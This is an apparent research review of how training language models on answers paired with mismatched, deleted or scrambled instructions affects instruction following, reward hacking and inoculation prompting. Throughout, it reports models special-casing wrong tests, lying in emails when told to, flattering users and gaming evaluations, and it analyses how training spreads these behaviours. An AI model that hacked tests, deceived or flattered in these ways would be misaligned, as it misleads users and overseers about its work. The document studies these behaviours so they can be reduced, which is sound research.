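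As Azarbal also pointed out, without a ratio that spans both prompts, the update contains no information about the generation prompt except what the completion carries. Completions can carry a lot of that information. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems that included a wrong test, under a prompt telling it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It wrote special cases 28% of the time. The researchers discarded those solutions and fine-tuned the model, with the prompt deleted, on 146 honest ones that they had checked with a judge model and partly by hand.

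Training on the honest solutions with the original prompt deleted increased hacking on new problems of the same kind, while training on the same solutions with the prompt left in place reduced it. The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each solution. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Although every final answer in the training data was honest, the model had learned to think about the tests in a way that the deleted prompt had called for.

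The same 146 solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. Several readers asked for a version trained on the code without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning causes the whole effect. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable.

The trained model responds to an instruction that is no longer there, which is a different fault from ignoring instructions. The absent features in the length example suggest that this would happen. Deleting the instruction can therefore pass on behavior that the developer wanted to remove, even when the model still follows the instructions it is given.

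### Lying on request

Azarbal and colleagues also used the lie-detector setting to explain their worry about instruction following. At the start of training, only about 25% of the model's emails were deceptive, but every email was paired with a training prompt that included the instruction "lie to the user". In about 75% of the pairs, then, the model did the opposite of what the prompt told it to do.

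If the team had used these hundred pairs for SFT, the loss would favor a model that lies 25% of the time when told to lie. The original model lied about 88% of the time after such a request. Using the formula from the length example, with q now the probability of a lie, the relevant part of the loss is

−0.25 log q − 0.75 log(1 − q)

This comes to 1.62 at q = 0.88 and 0.56 at q = 0.25. SFT would push the model hard toward ignoring the request.

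After training, the recontextualized models still lied about 80% of the time when told to, far more than the 25% that imitation would produce. Standard training had raised the figure to about 97%, so the request was slightly less effective after recontextualization.

This offers little reassurance, because it was a weak test of what contradictory pairs do to a model. GRPO doesn't imitate every answer, and the model learns nothing from an honest email with an average score for its group, whatever the prompt requested. The clipping problem also removed many completions from the update.

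The researchers found that their models were harder to prompt into misbehaving, which they consider a mixed result. This resistance may be welcome in a deployed assistant, but a developer sometimes needs to elicit bad behavior, for example to find the loopholes in a coding environment.

### The effect on unrelated instructions

To see whether the damage spread, the team used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or word count. None of these instructions involves lying, flattery or exploiting tests.

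In the evaluation-gaming setting, GPT-4.1-mini's score changed little. Standard training raised it slightly, and recontextualization mostly raised it by less. The pairing that had reduced gaming most, from "don't exploit" to "exploit", lowered the score by 0.9 points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, recontextualized models did not do consistently worse than the others.

For sycophancy, the team reported scores for every combination of prompts, along with AlpacaEval, which rates the general quality of replies:

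| Generation prompt | Training prompt | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before this training) | (none) | 23.3 | 60.1 |
| Neutral | Neutral (standard training) | 31.8 | 57.6 |
| Neutral | Be sycophantic | 29.3 | 55.5 |
| Don't be sycophantic | Neutral | 31.9 | 55.5 |
| Don't be sycophantic | Be sycophantic | 30.0 | 55.4 |

On IFEval, the three recontextualized models each scored about 2 points below the model given standard training, and standard training had itself lowered the score by 2.5 points. Replacing "don't be sycophantic" with a neutral prompt leaves no request in the training data for the answers to violate, but replacing it with "be sycophantic" means that many answers directly contradict their prompts. If training on such answers taught the model to disregard instructions in general, the second replacement should have lowered the score more than the first. The similar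 losses look more like a general effect of training on off-policy answers, though differences this small in one 8-billion-parameter model are not conclusive.

The largest loss was in the lie-detector setting, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at about 68% on IFEval. Standard training left it near 65%, while the worst recontextualized run fell to about 51%. This gap appeared only with the weak detector, and recontextualization did no worse than standard training with the strong one.

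This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that contradiction itself harms instruction following. With the strong detector, the model trained on "lie" prompts ended up deceiving in only 6% of its emails. Nearly all of its later training pairs would therefore have contradicted their prompts, yet its IFEval score held up. One reader had suggested checking whether instruction following suffers more where recontextualization brings no benefit, but the loss appeared where the method had helped most. Azarbal and colleagues don't explain why. Because the ratio problem distorted these runs, the 51% is a poor guide to what the corrected method would do.

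IFEval also doesn't directly test the theory of the loss, which predicts that a model will respond less to the feature that its training answers contradicted. Its scores measure responses to features that those answers didn't contradict. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured the response to the contradicted feature.

### Shifting the window

The researchers wanted to use the mismatch deliberately. Suppose a developer wants a model to be as honest as possible and has a set of honest answers. Training on these answers with a prompt that asks for honesty changes the model little, since that prompt would have produced them anyway. Training on them with a prompt that discourages honesty should change the model more. If it became more honest by the same amount under every prompt, the developer could then prompt it for honesty and get more honest answers than before. The researchers called this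 window shifting because the whole range of behavior that prompts can produce would move together.

The researchers first tested this on answer length, because models have plenty of experience with length requests and length is easy to measure. They wrote six groups of four short prefixes, ranging from "Respond briefly:" to "Leave no stone unturned", and had a model answer general requests with prefixes from one group. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 500 of these answers, paired with prefixes from another group or with no prefix, and measured how long its answers were with each group's prefixes.

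Two ratios summarize the results:

R = (length that the training prefix drew from the original model) / (length of the training answers)

U = (length of answers after training) / (length before training, under the same prefix)

R measures the mismatch, and is 1 when the training answers are as long as the prefix would have made them. U measures the change in the model, averaged over the prefixes used for testing. On a plot of log U against log R, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about −0.5, so that roughly

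log U = −0.5 log R, or U = R^(−0.5)

Suppose the original model writes 400 words under a certain prefix, and the training answers paired with that prefix are 100 words long. Then R is 4 and U is 4^(−0.5), or one half. A request that got 200 words before training will get about 100 afterward. If the training answers are instead four times as long as the original model's answers under the prefix, R is ¼ and answers roughly double in length.

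A slope of 0 would mean that training left the average length unchanged, and a slope of −1 would mean that answers shrank by the full factor of four under every prefix. The measured slope means that about half of the mismatch, on a logarithmic scale, carried over to the model's general behavior. The line fits well for GPT-4.1 (R² = 0.98), although longer training answers also increased lengths somewhat, whatever their prefix.

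However, the change varied around this average. It was largest under the prefixes used in training and smaller under prefixes that asked for something very different. When a prefix asked for short answers, the answers were also easier to lengthen than to shorten further. The range of answers across prefixes both shifted and narrowed.

### Measuring obedience to length requests

To measure the narrowing, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh calculated the model's average length under each kind of prefix, then the coefficient of variation (CV) of these averages, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A model that ignores length requests writes the same amount whatever the prefix, so its CV is 0.

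If six prefixes produce answers of 40, 100, 180, 250, 350 and 700 words, the mean is 270, the standard deviation is 217, and the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.80. Halving the length of every answer halves both the mean and the standard deviation, so the CV stays the same. This makes the CV a good measure here, because it isn't affected when all the lengths change by the same proportion. If only the 700-word answers drop to 100 words, the CV falls to 0.62.

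The researchers reported the CV for two sets of training answers. GPT-4.1 had written the short ones under "reasonably concise" prefixes and the long ones under prefixes asking for detail. In the table, the bold figures are the cases where the training prefix matched the one used to write the answers:

| Prefix in the training prompts | CV, short training answers | CV, long training answers |
|---|---|---|
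| (before training) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Short | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Medium-short | **0.82** | 0.49 |
| Medium | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Medium-long | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Long | 0.58 | **0.79** |
| Very long | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| None | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Training barely changed obedience when the prefix accurately described the answers. But the CV dropped from 0.81 to 0.29 when short answers followed a request for very long ones, and to 0.37 when long answers followed a request for short ones.

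Part of any such drop is unavoidable, since a model trained to answer "very long" requests briefly will do so when tested on them. In the invented example, this effect alone lowered the CV from 0.80 to 0.62. The measured drop is much larger, which suggests that the lengths of answers to the other requests also moved closer together. The unavoidable share depends on the original lengths.

These figures are the clearest support so far for the prediction that contradicting a visible feature weakens it, and that removing the feature does much less harm. With no prefix, the CV was 0.89 with short answers, a little higher than before training, but fell to 0.68 with long answers. Leaving the instruction out can therefore do harm too, but strongly contradicting it did far more.

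Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh raise another possible reason for the advantage of having no prefix. Without a length request, a model's answers vary widely in length, so a short answer is less surprising than it would be after a request for a very long one. The damage might depend on how improbable the training answers are under their prompt, whether or not they violate an instruction in it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked for prefixes that would give the same average length with more variation, but they didn't find any.

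The method also failed at its purpose because the model became less responsive to requests for very short or very long answers. When asked to be brief, GPT-4.1 trained on short answers with "long" prefixes could give answers 19.0% shorter than the original model's, compared with 20.1% after training on the same answers with no prefix. For long answers, the best increases were 5.7% with a mismatched prefix and 2.8% without one, which the researchers regard as practically the same. Mismatched prefixes shifted the average length further but brought no gain at the extremes.

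Moving the training prefix into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, helped slightly, but the difference was usually within the margin of error. Mixing answers written under several different prefixes preserved more of the model's obedience. In one of these mixtures, every prefix asked for a longer answer than the one it was paired with, but longer answers were still paired with prefixes that asked for more length.

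### Other models and reward hacking

The slope was similar in four other models, but the practical results were mostly worse. The last two columns of this table concern the shortest answers that any mismatched prefix could produce when the tester asked for brevity, and a negative number means that they were shorter:

| Model | Slope | R² | Compared with the original model | Compared with training without a prefix |
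|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.47 | 0.98 | −19% | +1.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.43 | 0.95 | −0.5% | +9.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.43 | 0.97 | −15.9% | −9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.42 | 0.90 | −0.4% | +30.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.42 | 0.92 | +3.3% | +27.1% |

Only GPT-4.1-nano did better with a mismatched prefix than with none. Qwen's and Llama's answers to requests for different lengths also became much more alike than those of the OpenAI models. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh suspect that poorly chosen training settings explain much of this, since they fine-tuned these two models on a different service, but they did not test that explanation. The table doesn't clearly show that larger models are less affected. The smallest of the three OpenAI models did nearly as well as the largest, and the two large open models did worst.

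The researchers then studied reward hacking, using Python problems with a wrong first test, like those Azarbal and colleagues had used. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 correct solutions, under system prompts that ranged from "don't hack" to an instruction to pass the tests no matter what. The original model behaved very differently under these prompts. After training, hacking fell steeply under most of the prompts, and the choice of training prompt made hardly any difference.

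So the window-shifting effect did not appear in the case that matters more for safety, possibly because a hundred good solutions had already removed most of the hacking and the prompts could change little. Azarbal and colleagues did find an effect in a similar experiment that trained the model on a selection of its own answers. As Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh describe it, training with a "hack" prompt led to less hacking when the tester gave a neutral or a "hack" prompt, but a neutral training prompt did slightly better when the tester said not to hack. This resembles the length results, in which the mismatch shifted the average but did not help someone already asking for the desired behavior.

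### From length to instructions in general

A length test is narrow but direct. The tester changes one feature of the prompt, keeps the rest, and counts words, so no judge model has to decide whether the response follows the instruction. The "short" and "very long" prefixes also ask for lengths the model wouldn't produce by default. This matters because a model's default response can satisfy an instruction that had no effect on it. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) addresses the same problem by giving small models familiar tasks with an instruction that conflicts with the usual goal, then counting how often they give the standard answer anyway.

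The CV measures how much the lengths differ, but not which requests got the longer answers. A model that wrote 700 words when asked to be brief and 40 when asked for everything it knew could have the same CV as one that followed the requests. Of the three rules in the earlier length example, the CV would detect the two that ignore the request but not the one that inverts it. Nothing in the results suggests that inversion happened, but a tester would have to check the individual averages to rule it out.

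Length can also change for reasons unrelated to length requests. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found that simple restrictions on wording, such as a ban on commas, caused instruction-tuned models to give much shorter and less detailed answers, which kept only 49.8% of the claims in the unrestricted answers. If a fine-tuned model writes less after "provide a comprehensive explanation", it may have discounted the request, or it may now write more briefly in general. The user sees the same result either way, but only the first is a fault in how the model treats instructions.

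In their length experiments, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh did not test whether a model that had learned to disregard "very long" would still follow other instructions, such as writing in French or returning a table. The IFEval results come closer to testing this, and they show losses of a few points at most, except in the runs with the weak lie detector. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that contradictory training mainly harms compliance with the kind of instruction it contradicts. But no one has run both tests on the same model, and the experiments also used different training methods.

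Fine-tuning can also weaken attention to instructions when the prompts don't contradict the completions. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes models trained to classify harmful requests using prompts that stated the task correctly. When the researchers then asked "is the user French?" about similar texts, the models still said yes to the harmful ones, although they had answered correctly before training. As with the robots whose scene gave away the task, the models had learned the task from the data and no longer needed the prompt to identify it. Any experiment on disconnected completions therefore needs a comparison with accurately labeled data. The length experiments include one, in which the CV hardly changed, from 0.81 before training to 0.82 and 0.79 after, so fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers can't explain the fall to 0.29.

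## Training with missing or scrambled instructions

Several groups have trained models on answers without instructions, and these models follow instructions fairly well. If training on answers that take no account of an instruction taught a model to disregard instructions in general, these models should be unable to follow them.

### Training on answers alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced every request in LIMA, a small set of 1,030 carefully chosen pairs of requests and answers, with an empty string. Ordinary instruction tuning minimizes −log p(y | x), where x is the request and y is the answer. Their method, response tuning, minimizes −log p(y | empty prompt), so the model learns what answers look like, p(y), but not which answer belongs to which request.

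The experiments used two base models with no assistant training, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. A judge model compared each model tuned on responses alone with the same base model tuned on full instruction-response pairs, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons and the response-tuned OLMo-7B won 43.7%, while the untuned models won 2.4% and 4.7%, respectively.

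Almost 10% of the answers begin by restating the question, which might have revealed the requests. But OLMo still won 43.3% of comparisons after the researchers removed most of these restatements. The base models might also have already been trained on instruction data. Meta has not ruled this out for Llama, but OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) repeated the test with four newer base models and three sets of answers. Human raters accepted between 81% and 97% of the response-tuned models' answers, compared with 86% to 99% for the instruction-tuned models and at most 6% for the untuned models.

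An acceptable answer can still miss part of the request. To measure this, An and colleagues used InFoBench, a benchmark that splits each request into separate requirements and counts the share that the answer meets:

| Base model | Untuned | Answers only | Full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 74% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 60% | 68% |

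Leaving out the instructions therefore lowered performance by 4 to 8 points. In one case, the request was for exam questions, each followed by keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

The drop in performance was sometimes much larger for refusals. An and colleagues mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers, so the model had to work out which requests to refuse. With one set of ordinary answers, Gemma-2-9B refused 88% of unsafe requests, compared with 92% after training on full pairs. With another set, Mistral-7B refused 41% instead of 69%, and Gemma-2-2B refused 25% instead of 69%.

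### What pretraining supplies

Hewitt and colleagues explain these results by proposing that a base model already associates requests with suitable answers but gives all such answers low probability. To check this, they drew pairs of requests with their answers and measured how often the model, given the first request, assigned a higher probability to its answer than to the second request's answer. A model whose probabilities didn't depend on the request would do so half the time. The untuned Llama did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

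Raising the probability of all answers by the same factor can be enough to make a base model follow an instruction, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model continues "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with another request ("Give me a recipe for cake"), the recipe, or an essay on the names of US states, in the ratio 95 : 4 : 0.01. If training multiplies the weight of every answer-like text by 1,000, the ratio becomes 95 : 4,000 : 10. The model now writes the recipe 97% of the time, although nothing in the training connected recipes with requests for them.

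Hewitt and colleagues also multiplied the base Llama model's probability for each next word by a factor from three handwritten rules. The rules gradually favored ending the answer, penalized words already used in it, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 fixed words. With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned one. None of the rules depends on the request, so any connection between the model's answers and the requests must come from pretraining.

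This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, the broader view that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly selects a format. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this a dominant perspective. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only kilobytes of information. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with extensive further training, which a change of format would not explain.

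Learning a format can also make a model less flexible. *One Token Away from Collapse* tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions under simple wording restrictions. The effects on the base models were small and inconsistent, from a gain of 7.1% to a loss of 11.2%, while the instruction-tuned versions lost between 17.4% and 48.1%. According to the paper, tuning teaches a model a few templates for good answers, and the model has no alternative when a restriction blocks them. The tuned models had learned from ordinary pairs of instructions and responses, so well-matched instructions do not prevent this problem.

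### Training on a single task

The training answers don't have to resemble the answers users will want. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the same two base models on one narrow task at a time. After training only on short Python programs, school mathematics, poems or recipes, the models won between 10.4% and 30.3% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned versions. A model trained only on poems could explain in ordinary prose how the US states got their names.

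The mathematics model closely imitated its training solutions when a request resembled a mathematics problem. Its other answers read normally but often ended with four hash marks and a number, as the training solutions did.

The exception was models trained to generate chess games from the players' ratings. They answered almost every request with a chess game, and won only 2.1% and 6.3% of comparisons. The researchers suspect this is partly because chess games open in so few ways. If so, very predictable opening words in the training outputs can be enough to make a model ignore the request.

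Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) went further in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* by removing tasks. They used the first half of a random web text as the prompt and had a GPT model write the rest. Base models trained on these continuations learned to follow instructions, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, already an assistant, improved enough to match its successor on one benchmark.

In both studies, however, the completions depend on their prompts, since a poem fits its title and a continuation fits the text before it. These experiments show that a model can learn to follow instructions without training on many kinds of them, but they do not test what happens when an answer goes against its instruction.

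### Misleading task descriptions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a model with 770 million parameters, small by current standards, on 756 language tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, one or two solved examples and the question.

Kung and Peng first stripped the task definitions of meaning, leaving only the list of possible labels for classification tasks and nothing for other tasks. Models trained this way scored almost as well as those trained on the full definitions. But the solved examples still showed what the task was, and each model was tested with the same kind of definition it had seen in training. The full definition was therefore largely redundant, like the robots' instructions. The experiment does not show whether a model trained without definitions would follow one that changed the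 task.

Next, they replaced the solved example with a wrong one in the right format, while keeping the correct answer to the question as the training target. This made no difference with up to 50 training questions per task and lowered scores slightly with 200. Wrong examples in testing lowered the scores of every model, including the one trained on them, which should have been unaffected if it had learned to ignore the example. This counts against the prediction that contradicting a visible feature teaches a model to ignore it, although a small model may have needed more training.

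Kung and Peng also compared the models with random guessing. Training on one question per task raised the share of answers in a valid format from 27% to 97%, and the share of correct answers on classification tasks from about 13% to 43%. Choosing a valid label at random scored 42.6%, so nearly all of the apparent gain in following instructions at that stage could have come from learning the format.

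Their later test of Alpaca, an assistant model with 7 billion parameters, gave a different result. Alpaca had not been trained on these tasks, and its score on those that require written answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when the definitions were removed, so it was using them.

### Scrambled wording

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the instructions instead of removing them. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in some or all of the instructions, then fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 instruction-response pairs. Most of these changes affected about a quarter of the words. Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training with every instruction damaged, compared with 78.1% after training on clean instructions. When the test instructions were damaged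 too, the gap widened, with scores of 72.8% and 71.4%.

In a separate experiment, they shuffled between 25% and 100% of the words in each instruction and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. Its scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were:

| Words shuffled | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K score | 56.0 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 |

The scores vary by about 2 points between measurements, so the pattern is weak, but shuffling clearly did no harm here. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the noise keeps a model from relying on particular phrasings. This is plausible because scrambling breaks up grammatical patterns, and *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that models learn to associate such patterns with subject areas, sometimes strongly enough to override a prompt's meaning.

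However, the training answers still depend on the scrambled instructions, so using the instructions still lowers the loss. "Paragraph the shorten following", for example, contains every word of the request, and a model can usually guess what it means. Shuffling whole instructions between examples would be very different because it would remove this dependence.

The benchmarks are also a poor measure of instruction following. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on MMLU and on a set of reasoning tasks than any tuned version in these smaller experiments. The test prompts included solved examples, so a base model could do well by continuing the pattern.

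### Missing and contradicted instructions

These results suggest that training without instructions mostly preserves the connection between instructions and answers learned in pretraining, while training with mismatched instructions pushes the model to ignore it. The reason is the same as in the length example. Let P(y) be the distribution of training answers. Response tuning pushes the model only toward p(y | empty prompt) = P(y), which doesn't specify how it should respond to an instruction. Shuffling the instructions among the answers pushes it toward p(y | x) = P(y) for every instruction x, unless it memorizes individual pairs.

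The best support for this from an experiment is still the length study by Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh, where removing the length request did much less harm than strongly contradicting it. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, made a related comparison with an instruction that the answers neither used nor violated. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics, with or without Meta's recommended safety text in every prompt. Then they made 400 harmful requests and counted how often the model gave a fully harmful answer:

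| Safety measure in the test prompt | Trained without safety text | Trained with safety text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| The same text as in training | 1.1% | 18.1% |
| Reminders before and after the request | 0.2% | 6.9% |
| An example of a refusal | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The safety text still worked well for the model that had not seen it in training, but it made harmful answers more common in the model that had. Lyu and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave harmful answers to 4.5% of the requests after training without the text and 27.0% after training with it.

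A rival explanation is that the model ties what it learns to the prompt format used in training. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes this effect for fixed system prompts and repeated phrases. On this account, training on mathematics made the model more compliant, mostly when it saw the same format again. That would explain the 18.1% and why the model trained without safety text did worst when tested without it. Whether it explains the third row is less clear. The reminders were not part of either training format, but they almost eliminated harmful answers in one model and made no difference in the other. However, they resemble Meta's safety text, so a partial match is possible.

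There is also evidence that an instruction can lose influence even when the training answers don't contradict it. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes a decline in models' use of the supplied context to training on answers that barely rely on what the user wrote.

### A direct test

A direct test would start from a model that already follows instructions and fine-tune copies of it on the same answers, changing only the instruction in the training prompts:

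1. the instruction that produced the answer
2. no instruction
3. an instruction taken at random from another pair
4. an instruction that asks for the opposite

The model should be an assistant, because the base models used in response tuning have no established habit of following instructions to lose. If the hypothesis is right, the first two copies should still follow instructions about equally well, and the other two should get worse at it. If the second copy did as badly as the fourth, the more likely cause would be training on off-policy answers in general.

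A fifth copy could separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of improbable answers, which the length study could not do. This copy would train without instructions, on answers that are as improbable as the fourth copy's but for a reason other than contradiction, such as an unusual style.

Testers would then need to change one instruction at a time while keeping the question fixed, using prompt formats that did not appear in training. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* points out that most studies of instruction tuning test whether a model can perform new tasks, not whether an instruction can override a familiar one. The test should therefore include requests that go against the model's usual behavior. Some should be of the kind that training contradicted and others of different kinds, to show whether any damage had spread.

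## Whether the model learns a general habit or a response to the prompt

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on answers in Spanish, and every training prompt contains the same added sentence. The trained model writes Spanish when a prompt contains that sentence. It may have learned a general habit of writing Spanish, a response to the sentence, or some of each. The training data don't determine what it will do when the sentence is missing, because they include no such prompts.

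An invented model with two numbers shows how the outcome can depend on the sentence. Let the probability of a Spanish answer be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b))

where a is the model's general tendency to write Spanish and b is what the added sentence contributes when it is in the prompt. The training loss depends only on the sum a + b, so it can't distinguish a rise in one from a rise in the other. Start with a = −4, which gives Spanish 2% of the time. Let training continue until p reaches 95% on the training prompts, and let it raise a and b equally:

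| Sentence added to the training prompts | Spanish on those prompts before training | Spanish after training, sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 95% |
| An irrelevant one (b starts at 0) | 2% | 37% |
| A request for Spanish (b starts at 4) | 50% | 7% |

All three models fit their training data equally well. When the prompt contains the irrelevant sentence, the model ties half of what it learns to that sentence. When the prompt contains the request, the model also has less to learn, because it already followed the request half the time before training.

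### Requesting the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting relies on the effect in the last row. The developer writes training prompts that request only the unwanted part of the behavior shown in the data, then removes the request before using the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose correct solutions they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model showed both habits even on 100 unrelated chat requests. When they instead trained it on the same solutions with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and tested it without that prompt, it answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish, and almost none of its answers were in capitals.

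In a second experiment, half of the solutions were in Spanish and half in French. With no added prompt, the trained model answered about 60% of requests in Spanish and 40% in French. When the training prompts for the Spanish solutions included the request for Spanish, the model reliably answered in French. Adding a request for French to the prompts for the French solutions had the opposite result. This is an easier case because only some training prompts contain the request, and its presence predicts the language. In the first experiment, every prompt contained the request, so the data contained no evidence that it was the cause.

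Tan and colleagues propose that requesting a trait in the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. Nothing in an English mathematics problem explains a Spanish answer, so the completion is disconnected from its input until an added sentence requests Spanish.

If this is right, the meaning of the sentence should matter, and several experiments found that it does. One tested emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Two inoculation prompts greatly reduced this misbehavior, one calling the assistant malicious and the other mentioning subtle errors in its code. A prompt worded almost the same as the second, but with no mention of errors, did not help.

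Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish answers. The prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, although only the earlier training connected it to Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and it is not clear from the experiment why.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) compared how strongly each candidate prompt drew out the unwanted behavior before training with how well it protected against that behavior when used in training. The two measures had correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the prompts drew out no reward hacking from a base model, yet some still protected against it. Wichers and colleagues attribute the lack of reward hacking to the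 base model's poor instruction following, but this doesn't explain the protection.

One of their tests closely resembles the brake light example. In a set of restaurant reviews, the ones that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and the rest always had low ones. A model trained on these reviews learned to rely on ambiance and did badly when the researchers reversed the correlation. Telling the model during training to rate ambiance reviews higher made it rely on ambiance less afterward, and the best such prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. As with the copycat remedy for robots, the developer has to know beforehand what the nuisance variable is.

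Inoculation can be sensitive to wording. When the unwanted behavior was agreeing with a user's wrong answer, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In some cases inoculation also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

### Mallen's argument about where completions come from

Inoculation prompting does not specify who writes the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model can write them while seeing the request, which keeps the data on-policy. With recontextualization, the model writes them under a more restrictive prompt, and the developer adds the permissive one later. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research and one of Wichers's co-authors, has argued that the first method should confine bad behavior better.

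Mallen's argument starts from the fact that different prompts lead to different ways of cheating. Suppose a model told to hack usually writes a special case for the wrong test, while a model without that instruction occasionally deletes the test file. If training rewards a special case written under the hacking instruction, the easiest way to make it more likely is to strengthen the instruction's influence, since the instruction already favors special cases. If training instead rewards a deleted file, with the hacking instruction pasted in afterward, the instruction has little influence on that behavior to strengthen. The update is then more likely to produce a general propensity, as in emergent misalignment. Mallen does not claim that the model will connect the behavior with the neutral prompt that produced it.

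The two-number model can express this if b is split into w × v, where v is how strongly the sentence favors the behavior and w is the weight the model gives to the sentence. If training adjusts a and w, a small step of size η on an answer that shows the behavior changes them as follows:

- a rises by η(1 − p)
- w changes by ηv(1 − p), so the sentence's contribution rises by ηv²(1 − p)

If v = 2, the sentence's contribution grows four times as fast as the general tendency. If v = 0, all of the learning goes into the general tendency, but training can also change v, so an irrelevant sentence could still gain influence. If v is negative because the sentence is an instruction to do the opposite, the step lowers w, and the model then gives the sentence less weight. GPT-4.1 similarly gave less weight to length requests after training on answers that contradicted them.

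This only illustrates the argument. A real network has many ways to make an answer more likely, and the one that training most easily produces may not resemble a single weight on the instruction.

The recontextualization team asked how training could attribute anything to a generation prompt that is absent during training. Mallen agreed that it could not, but said his argument requires only a mismatch between the behavior and the prompt that is present. Another reply was that the generation prompt shapes the reasoning in a completion as well as the final act. A model that hacks after being told not to may write that it knows this is forbidden and will do it anyway, which a model invited to hack has no reason to write. Training on such text could teach defiance along with hacking, even under a new prompt, because changing the prompt does not remove the defiant sentences.

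The reply gives a different mechanism from Mallen's but a similar warning, that recontextualization could backfire in some situations. However, this warning applies only to the hacks that still occur, and a generation prompt that forbids hacking usually reduces their number. Inviting hacks during generation produces more of them, a drawback that Mallen's argument about individual completions leaves out. In the evaluation-gaming test by Azarbal and colleagues, matching prompts always increased gaming.

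### What a deleted prompt leaves in the text

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* gives the best evidence that reasoning can carry the influence of a prompt. The researchers took honest solutions written under an instruction to pass the tests at any cost, deleted that instruction, and trained GPT-4o-mini on the solutions. The model hacked more after this training.

In one of these solutions, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expects 20 from the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model notes the error, considers adding a condition to work around it "if required", and then writes the correct function. A grader who looks only at the function finds nothing wrong, but training raises the probability of every token in the completion, including those about working around the test.

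One reader suggested that training changes a model more when the completions are surprising. The model would usually write correct code anyway, so training on it changes little. Without an instruction to do so, the model rarely deliberates about how to satisfy a broken test, so training on such deliberation changes more. The model then tends to act consistently with its own reasoning. If this explanation is right, the same data should reduce hacking in a model that already hacks often, because the honest ending is the surprising part for that model. The data did reduce hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

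The effect could instead be subliminal, meaning that a model passes on a trait through patterns in its output that have no visible connection to it. Such transmission works mainly between copies of the same model. But *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* found that the OpenAI models other than GPT-4o-mini also hacked more with the prompt deleted than with it kept, so visible reasoning seems to account for some of the effect. Subliminal transmission may add to it in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

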